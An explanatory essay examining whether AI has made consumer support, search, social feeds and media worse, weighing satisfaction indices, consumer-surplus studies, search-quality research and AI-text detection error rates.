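# Has AI Made Consumer Products and Media Worse? Enshittification, Engagement Optimisation and Quality Decline

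## The claim and its background

A common complaint about consumer technology in the 2020s is that artificial intelligence has made advertising, customer support, media and everyday software worse, and that companies let this happen because it is profitable. Much of the complaint comes from ordinary experience. *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere* (Tan, 2026) describes a typical case in which a company refuses a refund, the customer goes to its website for help, and a chatbot offers a menu that leaves out the problem and gives no way to reach a person. New York City's consumer regulator proposed a rule against such "doom loops" in October 2026, as Gold reported in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (2026). From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect a stuck customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according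 to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

A February post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American law blog, gave a fuller account. A wifi extender for the writer's Xfinity broadband did not work. The writer went through five automated agents, suspected one of making up an answer to end the call, and got a technician's visit only after reaching the fifth. The technician found a weak signal on the line, installed a new router, said the extender was defective and recommended a cheaper and better one from Google. To return the extender, the writer had to go back to the chatbots. Partway through, the writer asked, "Does Xfinity actually program these outcomes?"

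Complaints of this sort run together four claims, any of which could be false while some of the others hold:

1. Quality has fallen: the product serves its users less well than it used to.
2. AI caused the fall.
3. Commercial incentives explain why companies allow it.
4. Users are worse off even after counting the benefits, such as lower prices, faster answers or free content.

Later sections test these four. The Xfinity case alone cannot settle any of them. A weak line and a broken extender have nothing to do with AI, and nobody knows how long the same return would have taken with hold music and phone menus. The question of cause is harder still. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, quotes the city's commissioner, Samuel Levine, as saying that companies have used technology to "stymie refunds" and that the city worries AI will make this worse.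 The practice he describes is an old one, and his point about AI is a forecast. The proposed rule also covers old phone menus, as the chatbot consultant Brinsa points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026). When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bank chatbots were leaving people without help for their particular problems (CFPB, 2023), ChatGPT was about six months old, so its kind of AI was probably too new to account for much of the trouble.

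Brinsa describes a measure that the support industry calls containment, the number of conversations that never reach a paid employee. A customer who gives up raises that number as much as one who leaves satisfied. This is a reason to suspect companies of designing bots to wear people down, but it doesn't establish that any of them does. Some customers also prefer the bots. In a survey by FedEx and the polling firm Morning Consult, 53% of those who had used AI-based support while returning a product found it more satisfying than a human agent, the trade magazine Chain Store Age reported in *FedEx*. FedEx makes money from returns and has an interest in the answer, but the figure is a reason not to assume that the doom loop is typical. Customers could even come out ahead with worse support if the company cut its prices by more than the better support was worth to them.

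### Recommender systems and generative AI

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating generative AI as the same technology as recommender systems and ad targeting, which are older. Amazon was recommending products by the late 1990s, Google was ranking ads by bid and click rate in the early 2000s, and similar methods came to order most social media feeds during the 2010s. Generative AI reached the public at scale only in late 2022.

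A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders a feed or list accordingly. When someone opens a video app, the system gathers candidate videos and uses the past behaviour of that person and similar users to estimate how likely the person is to click on, finish or share each one. It combines these estimates into a score for each video and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. Whatever the person does next becomes data for later predictions.

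Ad targeting uses the same procedure but also takes payment into account. Commonly, an advertiser bids an amount per click, and the platform multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a click. If one advertiser bids $2 for an ad with a 1% chance of a click, each showing is worth an average of 2 cents to the platform. A rival that bids only 60 cents for an ad with a 5% chance gets the slot, because each showing of its ad is worth 3 cents. Better predictions therefore let a platform earn more from the same ad space.

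Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became widely available in mid-2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT and competing chatbots and assistants run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of generative AI. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To reply, the model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't guarantee truth, so an LLM can produce fluent text that is false. People in the field call this a hallucination, the same word the Xfinity customer used for the suspect answer.

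Some automation that people blame on AI belongs to neither type. Phone menus follow rules that somebody wrote, and so do older chatbots that match keywords to canned replies.

Distinguishing recommenders from generators helps identify what caused a decline. Recommenders change which existing things people see, while generators change what exists and how much it costs to make. Dates alone can settle some disputes, because mass use of generative AI came too late to have caused a decline that was over by 2021, whereas a recommender could have caused it. Other cases depend on both technologies. An AI-made video costs very little to make, but it reaches a large audience only if a recommender ranks it highly, and many makers would not bother if views earned them no money.

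Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, describe one such video, a 60-second melodrama about poverty and betrayal among humanoid cats, which drew 186.5 million views. They also note that, according to Facebook vice president Jagjit Chawla, the site treats AI-made posts the same as human ones and shows more of them if users like and share them. Under that policy, the feed has no separate test for quality.

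### How platforms earn money

Whether a company loses money by making its product worse depends partly on who its customer is. On ad-funded services such as social networks, search engines and free video sites, users pay nothing and advertisers are the customers. Revenue is roughly the time people spend, multiplied by the ad load (ads shown per unit of use) and the price per ad. A person who sees 40 ads in an hour, at $10 per thousand showings, brings in 40 cents. The platform can raise that sum by lengthening the visit, adding ads or targeting them better. Users' satisfaction affects revenue only indirectly, through whether they come back and whether advertisers still want to reach them.

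With a subscription, the user is the customer, and revenue depends on the fee, the number of subscribers and how long they stay. This ties income more closely to satisfaction, but people also stay because leaving is a nuisance, so companies are tempted to make a service easy to join and hard to cancel. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026) sets out a "click to cancel" rule against this practice. Broadband companies have much the same incentive, because they still collect the monthly fee while a customer tries to resolve a problem with a chatbot, whereas sending a technician costs them money.

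Online marketplaces have two sets of customers. Shoppers pay for goods, and outside sellers pay commissions, delivery charges and, on many sites, advertising fees for a better place in the search results. A seller will pay to have its own item at the top of the page, where a shopper wants the most suitable one. Amazon collects all these fees from sellers, and also sells its own goods and the Prime subscription. YouTube sells both advertising and a subscription that removes it.

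Recommenders and ad targeting mostly raise the revenue from each visit. Generative AI has so far mattered more for making support, content and code cheaper to produce, though companies have also begun to sell it and put advertising in it. A firm that uses it to cut costs gains even if the result is slightly worse, as long as few customers leave.

### "Enshittification" and "slop"

The two words people use most for this decline both predate generative AI. The Oxford English Dictionary records "enshittification" from 2013. The Canadian writer Cory Doctorow made it popular with a blog post of 15 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and a longer essay the following January. He used the word to describe how a platform gets worse in stages, first serving its users, then its business customers at the users' expense, and finally only itself. His main examples were Amazon, Facebook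 and Google Search, which he criticised chiefly for their fees, their advertising and the difficulty of leaving them.

The American Dialect Society chose "enshittification" as its word of the year for 2023, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary did the same for 2024. By then people were applying it to supermarket self-checkouts and the airline Qantas. In a 2025 book, Doctorow explicitly gave readers permission to use it loosely. Loose use is harmless in conversation, but it turns a claim about how and why platforms decline into a general statement that things are worse, so the following sections use the narrow sense.

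"Slop" is much older. According to DW, Merriam-Webster dates the sense of soft mud to the 1700s and that of food waste, as in pig slop, to the 1800s, with "rubbish" coming later. Li and Banks trace the word back further, to about 1400 and Old English terms for dung and slime. They also found it on the anonymous forum 4chan from February 2010, where users applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and formulaic. People began applying it to AI only after image generators arrived.

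Oxford chose "brain rot" over "slop" as its 2024 word of the year, according to Willison's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Merriam-Webster and *The Economist* both chose "slop" for 2025, according to Axios's *"Slop" to the top* (2025). The dictionaries define it slightly differently. Merriam-Webster's new sense, quoted in Fortune (2025), covers low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity. Cambridge's, from June 2025, covers very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI created it, so it can include content made without AI. Merriam-Webster's editors also wrote, "People found it annoying, and people ate it up" (quoted in Ranara, *'Slop' is Merriam-Webster’s 2025 Word of the Year*, 2025), and any account of the subject has to address that remark.

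### How users describe AI slop

Most definitions of "AI slop" come from dictionary editors and journalists. To find out what ordinary users mean by it, Li and Banks, two researchers at Syracuse University, collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase from six Reddit forums, dated from January 2023 to 7 October 2025. Some of the forums are for sharing AI failures, and others are about YouTube, Instagram, Facebook or TikTok. One researcher labelled the ideas in each post and grouped the labels into themes, and the other checked the grouping and helped revise it. A post could fall under several themes. People who use the phrase tend to be annoyed already, so the theme counts show what they complain about but not how many users share the complaint.

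Faults in the content itself made up the largest theme, with 305 entries. The most common were visual errors (108), such as merged bodies, distorted faces and an exit sign that read "expror". Cruelty and other moral offences followed (92), many of them involving cartoonish animals in distress. Incoherent stories accounted for 63 and falsehoods for 39. In a further 35, users objected that a machine had made the content. One user liked the message of an AI-made picture about accepting a transgender child but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Li and Banks expect that some of these concerns may fade as the tools improve. Better generators will presumably stop misspelling signs, but they would not satisfy people who object to content because a machine made it.

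The second theme (110 entries) concerned the platforms. Users described feeds full of near-identical videos, sites made worse for profit, and suspiciously high like counts. Some had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but the slop came back. These complaints are largely about recommender systems, although the users classed them as complaints about AI-generated content.

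Users pushed back in another 103 entries, most often by assigning blame (60). The people they blamed were creators, advertisers, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg. Some wrote of "human slop". These responses are a popular version of the claim about incentives, and are evidence of what users believe about companies' motives rather than of the motives themselves.

The smallest theme, with 80 entries, fits poorly with the rest. In 68 of them, people said they enjoyed the material, sometimes guiltily, and some argued that what they liked was too good to count as slop. That is about one post in eight, even though the researchers gathered the sample by searching for an insult. Li and Banks include this disagreement in their definition of AI slop as flawed AI-made material that audiences argue over and that platforms' ranking and payment systems keep in circulation. The definition fits how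 people talk, but it makes slop hard to count, because you can't tell from a video alone whether its audience disagrees about it.

The other 12 entries in that theme expressed nostalgia for an earlier internet, especially the old YouTube, with its personal channel pages and annotations (notes that creators could lay over their videos). Many of these users saw slop as the end of that era. YouTube removed the last annotations in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT was released.

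## What it means for a product to get worse

Whether quality has fallen depends on what "quality" means, and people in this debate use the word for at least five things:

- the average item on offer, such as the mean rating of all the books in a shop
- the best item a user can find with reasonable effort
- the experience a user actually has, including the time and trouble it took
- value for the price
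- quality for the worst-served users, such as a customer whose problem is missing from the chatbot's menu

One change can improve some of these and harm others. If a broadband company replaces most of its call centre with a chatbot and cuts bills by $5 a month, customers whose connections never fail get better value. The few with an unusual fault may spend an afternoon trying to reach a technician.

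Something similar may have happened in Britain's energy market. The *Energy Consumer Satisfaction Survey* (2026), commissioned by the regulator Ofgem and the charity Citizens Advice, found that 77% of customers were satisfied with their supplier's customer service, matching the record high. Yet satisfaction had fallen among people who had contacted their supplier in the previous three months. The overall figure could have stayed high because other customers were happier, or because fewer people needed to get in touch.

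The same people may also be badly served by one company after another. The Institute of Customer Service (2026), a British membership body, found that 58% of customers in poor financial health felt companies cared about them, compared with 77% of better-off customers. Average satisfaction was rising at the time. Six months later it was slightly higher, and the Institute warned of a widening gap between the best companies and the rest.

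### The composition effect

Suppose an online shop sells 100 books with an average rating of 4.0, then adds 200 new ones with an average of 3.0. The average across all 300 books falls to (100 × 4.0 + 200 × 3.0) / 300 ≈ 3.33, though none of the old books has changed. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in the set of items rather than in the items themselves.

Readers lose only if the good books become harder to find. If the shop keeps the old books at the top of its results, someone who buys from the first page does as well as before. If it shuffles all 300 together and readers choose blindly, their average falls to 3.33. If three purchases in four are still old books, it falls only to 3.75. Careful readers can protect themselves by reading samples, but in the shuffled shop they would have to open about three books, on average, to find an old one. At five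 minutes a sample, finding each good book takes an extra ten minutes, and ratings don't measure that time.

Readers gain if some of the new books suit them. A guide to keeping one rare breed of gecko might bore nearly everyone but be exactly what one reader wanted, and a dull thriller may be good value at $1 for a train journey. Earlier research gives this some support. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), online catalogues and recommendation tools shifted buying towards niche products and benefited consumers substantially, because people could reach more of what was on sale. But those tools made searching easier, so this doesn't show that a larger catalogue helps when searching gets harder.

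The example also assumes that the old books stay on sale and that people keep writing others like them. If cheap new books took enough sales to drive good authors out, the best book available would eventually get worse too, so sales data from the real book market matter.

### Measures of quality and what they miss

Satisfaction indices average customers' answers to survey questions. *The UK Customer Satisfaction Index (UKCSI)* (2026), a guide from the Institute of Customer Service, describes the main British index. People rate an organisation they have dealt with in the past three months on more than 25 measures, and the national score is the mean of 13 sector scores. A five-point fall in one sector would therefore lower the national score by less than 0.4 points. Answers also depend on expectations, so customers who have come to expect bad support may rate the same service higher than they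 once would have.

Complaint counts and customer satisfaction can rise together. The Institute of Customer Service (2022) found that the share of UK customers who had experienced a problem rose from 14.9% in July 2021 to 17.3% in July 2022, the highest since 2008 according to UK Power Networks' *Customer complaints hit all time high*. The satisfaction index also reached a record that month, at 78.4. Customers with a problem gave an average score of 67.2 and the rest gave 80.7, so the extra problems would have lowered the index by only about 0.3 points, which improvements elsewhere could easily outweigh. A worse flaw in complaint counts is that they fall when a company makes complaining harder.

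Repeat contacts, where customers come back about the same problem, can reveal that a chatbot is closing cases without solving them, but this measure misses customers who give up. The British index has a related measure, the share of experiences that customers considered "right first time", which reached a record 83.2% in January 2026. Star ratings come only from people who chose the product and then took the time to rate it, so a mediocre book that reaches only its fans can outscore a better one with a wide readership. Sellers can also buy fake reviews.

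High usage can mean that people like a product, that they can't easily leave it, or that it now takes longer to do the same job. If people need two searches where one used to be enough, a search engine's query count doubles. ACSI (2026), the organisation behind the American Customer Satisfaction Index, argues that rising switching costs are keeping many dissatisfied customers from leaving, which it calls "pent-up customer defection". If that is right, companies could keep their customers for years while service got worse, then lose many of them quickly once leaving became easier.

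Quality-adjusted price indices try to measure value for money directly. If a laptop costs $800 two years running but the second year's model has extra memory worth $100 to buyers, statisticians treat this as a $100 price cut. The method works well for features that have a market price but badly for customer support. If a broadband bill stays at $60 while help gets slower, the index will usually show no change. Free services have no price to adjust.

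Economists can also ask how much money a product is worth to its users. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose maximum was at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and everyone else paid nothing and got no access.

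This gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose the assistant is worth £5 a week to someone. If they bid £3 and the price is £4, they miss a purchase that would have left them £1 better off. If they bid £8 and the price is £7, they pay £2 more than it is worth to them. But even honest bids reflect income as well as benefit, so a well-off person may bid more than a poorer person whom the assistant would help more.

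### Revealed and stated preference

Revealed preference is what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference is what they say they want on reflection. Most of the evidence that users like a product is revealed preference, while most complaints are stated preference. The two diverge partly because people can state a preference without having to act on it. In the July 2026 British survey, 34.4% of customers preferred excellent service even if it cost more, and only 11.6% put price above everything (Institute of Customer Service, 2026). Companies have reason to doubt that so many customers would actually pay more.

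Behaviour can also mislead. Out of habit or boredom, people click on things they would not choose if they stopped to think, so they can find slop annoying and still eat it up, as Merriam-Webster remarked they did. They may also click because they have no good alternative.

Another reason is that the value of some products depends on who else uses them. Brookings, an American think tank, describes an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with US college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Almost all of them would pay to keep their access, yet many wished the platforms did not exist. The researchers call this a "product market trap".

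A person can sincerely want to keep using an app and also wish it had never existed. Suppose a student would be $10 a month better off if the app had never existed, but $50 a month worse off than she is now if she alone quit and lost touch with her friends. She would pay up to $50 a month to stay, so a measure based on her choices would count the app as a $50 benefit, even though she is $10 worse off than she would be in a world without it.

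Some of the demand for generative AI may come from this pressure. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* describes a study in which parents considered what they would pay for an AI subscription for their teenage children. The amount rose by $1.83 for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of local teenagers using AI. An increase from 20% to 80% would add about $11, although the subscription itself would be the same. Some of the increase could reflect a belief that a popular tool must be useful, rather than fear of falling behind.

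### National satisfaction since 2015

The two best-known series of national satisfaction scores, both on 100-point scales, show no shared drop after 2022. Scores should have dropped in both if AI had made consumer products much worse in general.

| | US index | UK index |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 / January 2020 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
| Mid-2022 | 73.0 | 78.4 |
| Mid-2024 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Mid-2025 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
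| Mid-2026 | 76.1 | 78.3 |

In ACSI's quarterly figures (2026), American customer satisfaction was 76.1 in the second quarter of both 2015 and 2026. It reached 76.9 in 2017, fell to 73.0 by mid-2022, then rose to a record 78.0 in early 2024 and has declined since. ACSI calls the latest fall the second largest this century, but its table shows two larger quarterly falls, in late 2004 and early 2020.

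Customer satisfaction followed a different pattern in Britain. By January 2020 the index had fallen in five surveys running, to its lowest level since July 2015, according to the Institute of Customer Service's *UK Customer Satisfaction Index* (2020). It then rose to a record high in 2022, fell to 75.8 in July 2024 and has risen in all four surveys since. The July 2026 score draws on 59,500 ratings from two rounds of surveys, in autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Institute's *UKCSI* (2026). Because each score shares one round with the score before it, a sudden change would take a year to show up in full.

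So American satisfaction rose while British satisfaction fell, and then both trends reversed. People in both countries got the same chatbots and much the same feeds at about the same time, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of either trend. ACSI blames market concentration and switching costs. In an interview with Customer Experience Dive (2025), Forrest Morgeson, a marketing professor and former ACSI research director, attributed the American decline to a combination of price, quality and quantity. He said customers feel they are "still getting less than what I got five or 10 years ago".

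Whistl's *Guide to the UK Customer Satisfaction Index* (2026) reports that complaint handling improved more than any other part of the index in the year to July 2026, rising 4.0 points to 63.8. That is still far below the overall score, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots were making British complaint handling worse across the board, even though this is where one might expect them to do the most damage.

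None of these indices is precise enough to settle much by itself. The research firm Forrester publishes a rival American index of customer experience. According to Forrester's *Customer Experience Quality In The US Falls To An(other) All-Time Low*, it fell for four years in a row to a record low in 2025, a decline that covered most of the period when ACSI's scores were rising. In 2026 Forrester's index rose, according to its *Emotion Leads CX Quality Rebound In The US*, while ACSI's fell. Both organisations sell help with customer satisfaction and gain when companies worry about it.

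National averages also cover cars, groceries and many other products that AI has barely affected, so a serious decline in search or social media could go unnoticed in them. To detect such a decline, researchers need narrower comparisons, such as between companies that adopted AI and similar ones that did not.

### Consumer surplus from generative AI

The main evidence that users have benefited comes from estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a service worth $50 to them has a surplus of $30. All of a free chatbot's value to its users is surplus, and almost none of it appears in GDP.

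Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed measuring the surplus from free digital goods by asking large numbers of people what they would accept to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the idea to chatbots by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

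The researchers used 1,908 usable answers from March 2026 to estimate the share of users who would refuse at each price up to $500. The area under that curve gives the average value, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 12 months and about 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, about twelve times the estimated worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025.

Newer figures are higher. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so growth over those months came from new users.

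The average, $124.50, is far above the median, which was about $11.40 in March. Half of users would therefore give up the tools for a month for $11.40 or less. (The paper gives the 2025 median as both $3.39 and $2.27.) The 12% who refused even $500 contribute $60 of the average if each is counted at exactly $500. Their true valuations may be higher, which would make the estimate too low, as the researchers point out. But the estimate is also sensitive to careless answers. If one respondent in twenty placed little value on the tools but refused every offer out of habit or suspicion, this would add about $25 to the average and $35 billion to the annual total.

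The offers were also hypothetical. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) explains that some earlier studies are more credible because participants might really have had to give up the service, so a careless answer could have had real consequences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that people who join online survey panels may be keener on technology than most. They argue that such biases probably stay similar between surveys, which would make the growth more reliable than the level.

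A harder problem is that the question compares life with chatbots to a month without them in a world that AI has already changed. If AI-made pages have made ordinary web search worse, people will want more money to give up their chatbot, which raises the estimated benefit. The same goes for a worker who needs the tools only because colleagues have them. The estimates also leave out harm to people who don't use chatbots, such as an illustrator who loses commissions.

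Even so, the surplus is large enough that anyone who thinks users are worse off overall has to point to large harms. Such harms are easier to find for some users than for others. A year of chatbot access is worth about $137 to the median user, so losing a $150 refund in a doom loop would leave that user worse off.

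## Telling AI's effect from older trends

A product that got worse after its maker adopted AI may have got worse for other reasons. AI's effect is the difference between the product as it is now and as it would be if the company had not adopted AI. Suppose 80% of a company's customers were satisfied before it installed a chatbot and 70% are satisfied now. If a price rise would have brought the figure down to 72% anyway, the chatbot accounts for only two of the ten percentage points. The chatbot could also have done harm if satisfaction had stayed at 80%, because the figure might otherwise have risen to 85%.

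The answer also depends on which kinds of AI we imagine removing. An internet without generative AI would still have recommender systems and targeted advertising. If those were removed too, it would be so different that nobody can say much about it with confidence, so most of the usable evidence concerns generative AI.

### Complaints from before generative AI

Many current complaints are much older than ChatGPT. By early 2011 Google faced "stinging criticism" of its search results, according to the San Jose Mercury News' *Google alters search to fight spam* (2011). Critics blamed "content farms", sites that tried to attract clicks by turning out articles on whatever people were searching for. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow as an example. People wrote those articles, but the description would fit many AI-made sites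 today.

Google announced its response on 24 February in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). A new ranking formula, later known as Panda, pushed down sites that copied from others or offered little of use, and it noticeably changed 11.8% of American queries. Google checked the formula against data from a browser extension that let users block sites, and found that it dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites they blocked most. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and added refinements that affected another 2% of US queries. *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda reached other languages in August, typically affecting 6–9% of queries. These figures don't measure how much the results improved, but Google is unlikely to have changed nearly one in eight American searches to fix a minor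 problem.

The practices in customer support, advertising and software are also older than AI. In 2003 Dell stopped sending some business customers' calls to India after they complained about the service. Two years later the American entrepreneur Paul English published a list of ways to get past companies' phone menus and reach a person. Adobe began requiring a subscription for new versions of Photoshop in 2013, and in 2016 Google raised the maximum number of ads above its desktop search results from three to four. These few examples don't show how fast the practices were spreading before AI arrived, which one would also need to know to estimate what AI has added.

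### "Is Google Getting Worse?"

The best-known test of the complaint that search has got worse began on 24 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) turned two lists of product categories into 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For each query, the study collected the top 20 results, excluding ads, from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. It repeated this about every two weeks from late October until 19 September 2023 and analysed 6.6 million results in all.

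They paid most attention to affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through or buys. A site that lives on commissions can do better by chasing a high ranking than by testing products properly. These links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% of those from Bing and 41% of those from DuckDuckGo. As a baseline, the researchers used ChatNoir, a simple academic search engine that searches a fixed collection of popular web pages. Only 18% of its results had affiliate links, and only 2.35% of the whole collection did. (The abstract says that most search results use affiliate marketing, which doesn't match these figures.)

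Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average than those further down, and their wording was more repetitive. The researchers also classified the most common sites by hand. Of the 45 in Google's results, they classed four as spam and seven as "review farms", which produce shallow reviews in bulk. Only one was a dedicated review site that did real product tests.

Over the year, Google's results improved slightly on affiliate spam. The number of links on the most heavily monetised pages dropped after Google updated its ranking, then gradually rose again until the next update. On Bing, the same measure fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. However, vocabulary became less varied in results from all the search engines, which the researchers took as a sign of declining text quality. They concluded that search companies and spammers were in a constant struggle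 with no clear winner.

ChatGPT did not cause the affiliate spam in Google's results, which was more common in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, than a year later. ChatGPT might have contributed to the loss of variety in vocabulary, but cheap human writing could have the same effect, and the study's measures can't distinguish the two.

The study also cannot show whether Google was better in 2012, because it has no data from before August 2022. Nobody rated how useful the results were, and affiliate links are only a rough guide to usefulness. For example, *The New York Times*'s Wirecutter earns affiliate commissions, yet the researchers counted it among the authentic review sites. According to Fortune (2024), Google objected that the study looked narrowly at product reviews. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* adds that the study did not cover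 Google's last reviews update.

Later research has looked for AI text directly. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched Bing for 10,000 how-to queries between February and August 2025. Of the sites it could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of AI text, and about two-thirds of the queries had at least one such site in the top 20 results. In a large web archive, the share of such sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. The effect of this large increase on readers depends on what the AI sites replaced. Readers lost little if an AI site replaced a content farm, but more if it replaced a page by an enthusiast with first-hand experience.

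Repeating the 2022–23 study would now be difficult. According to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has been serving altered result pages to suspected tracking software since September 2026, and one tracking company found such pages in 8.0% of its data. Some marketers have also shifted their efforts to AI answers. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of promotional articles that appear as sources in those answers.

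### Comparing companies with and without AI

In a field experiment, a working business randomly chooses who gets the new treatment. A bank could send a random half of its customers to a chatbot and the other half to staff, then compare how many problems each group got solved. Apart from chance differences, the groups should differ only in the kind of support they received, so the staff group's results estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. Alibaba has run such trials of AI in customer support.

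An experiment that compares two groups can't measure an effect that reaches both. If AI-made pages crowd out better ones across the web, for instance, there is no unaffected group to compare against, because everyone searches the same web. Companies also choose which experiments to run and which results to publish.

Where there is no experiment, researchers often use difference-in-differences. They compare the change at companies that adopted AI with the change over the same period at similar companies that did not. Suppose complaints per 1,000 customer contacts go as follows:

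| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Firms that do not | 18 | 25 | +7 |

Complaints per 1,000 contacts rose from 20 to 30 at the adopters and from 18 to 25 at the firms without AI. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between these increases, (30 − 20) − (25 − 18) = 3 extra complaints per 1,000 contacts. On this estimate, complaints at the adopters would have risen to 27 without AI, so looking only at the adopters would wrongly attribute the whole increase of 10 to AI.

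The estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that complaints at both groups of firms would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted AI. The groups start at different levels, which the assumption allows.

The assumption fails if struggling firms adopt first. A company with too few staff and a growing backlog has more reason than most to try a chatbot, and its complaints were probably going to rise faster anyway. If the adopters' complaints would have risen by 10 without AI, its true effect is zero. If they would have risen by 12, AI prevented 2 complaints per 1,000 contacts, and the method makes a benefit look like a harm. The error can go the other way if well-run firms adopt first. If their complaints would have risen by only 4 without AI, the true effect is 6.

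Researchers usually check whether complaints at the two groups followed the same trend before anyone adopted AI. If complaints at the future adopters were already growing faster, the estimate is suspect. A similar trend in earlier years is reassuring, but it can't rule out a separate problem that began around the time of adoption. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. If, without AI, complaints at both groups would have grown by the same percentage rather than the same number, the adopters would have reached about 27.8, and the estimated effect falls to 2.2.

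### Errors in AI detection

Measuring how much content AI has produced usually means relying on software that guesses from the text. Take a detector that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and run it on 1,000 posts:

| True AI share | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 95 | 18 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 285 | 14 | 29.9% |

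The detector estimates the share of AI content fairly accurately when such content is common. When the true share is only 1%, it reports about 3%, and about two in three of the items it flags are not AI-generated. It measures changes in the share more reliably. If its error rates stay constant, a true rise of 10 percentage points shows up as 9.3. But these rates may change, because new models write differently and people pick up phrases from chatbots.

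Researchers can estimate an AI-text detector's false-alarm rate by running it on pages from before ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), published by Pew Research Center, tested 490,000 English-language pages from 2021 to 2026. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, when there was very little AI text, and Pew says those flags probably include misclassified human writing. In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of all the pages, ten times its likely false-alarm rate, so most of those flags are probably correct.

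Other kinds of page cause far more false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used much the same detector, set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human writing in standard test material. On real pages from before 2022, and so before ChatGPT, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. A commercial detector did better, flagging only 2 of 20,100 early pages.

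After correcting for both false alarms and missed AI text, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English-only pages the figure is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10% from a month earlier, though both studies used the same archive. Missed AI text explains little of the gap. If the Pew detector caught 72% of AI pages, as it did in one benchmark test, correcting for its errors would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how each team selected pages and decided when to flag them. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

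Errors matter most when someone uses a detector to judge a single piece of writing. One of the human-written sites that He and Govindan's system misclassified was an online Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data that its wording looks predictable to a detector. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

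### Memory, blame and expectations

A different weakness of surveys and reviews is that people can misjudge whether something has declined and why. They may, for example, remember the past as better than it was. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming less moral. On 84% of the questions, most respondents reported a decline. Yet people's survey answers about how those around them behaved at the time did not become more negative over the decades. Cooperation in laboratory games rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017, but even participants paid for accuracy guessed that it had fallen by about 10, according to PsyPost.

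Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that people perceive moral decline because they hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than their good ones. They studied morality, not products, but the same thing could easily happen with customer support. Someone may remember the agent who fixed everything in 2015 and forget the 40 minutes on hold. People were also already complaining about the Google of early 2011, which some may now miss. It is safer to ask people every year to rate the service they currently get, as the national satisfaction indices do.

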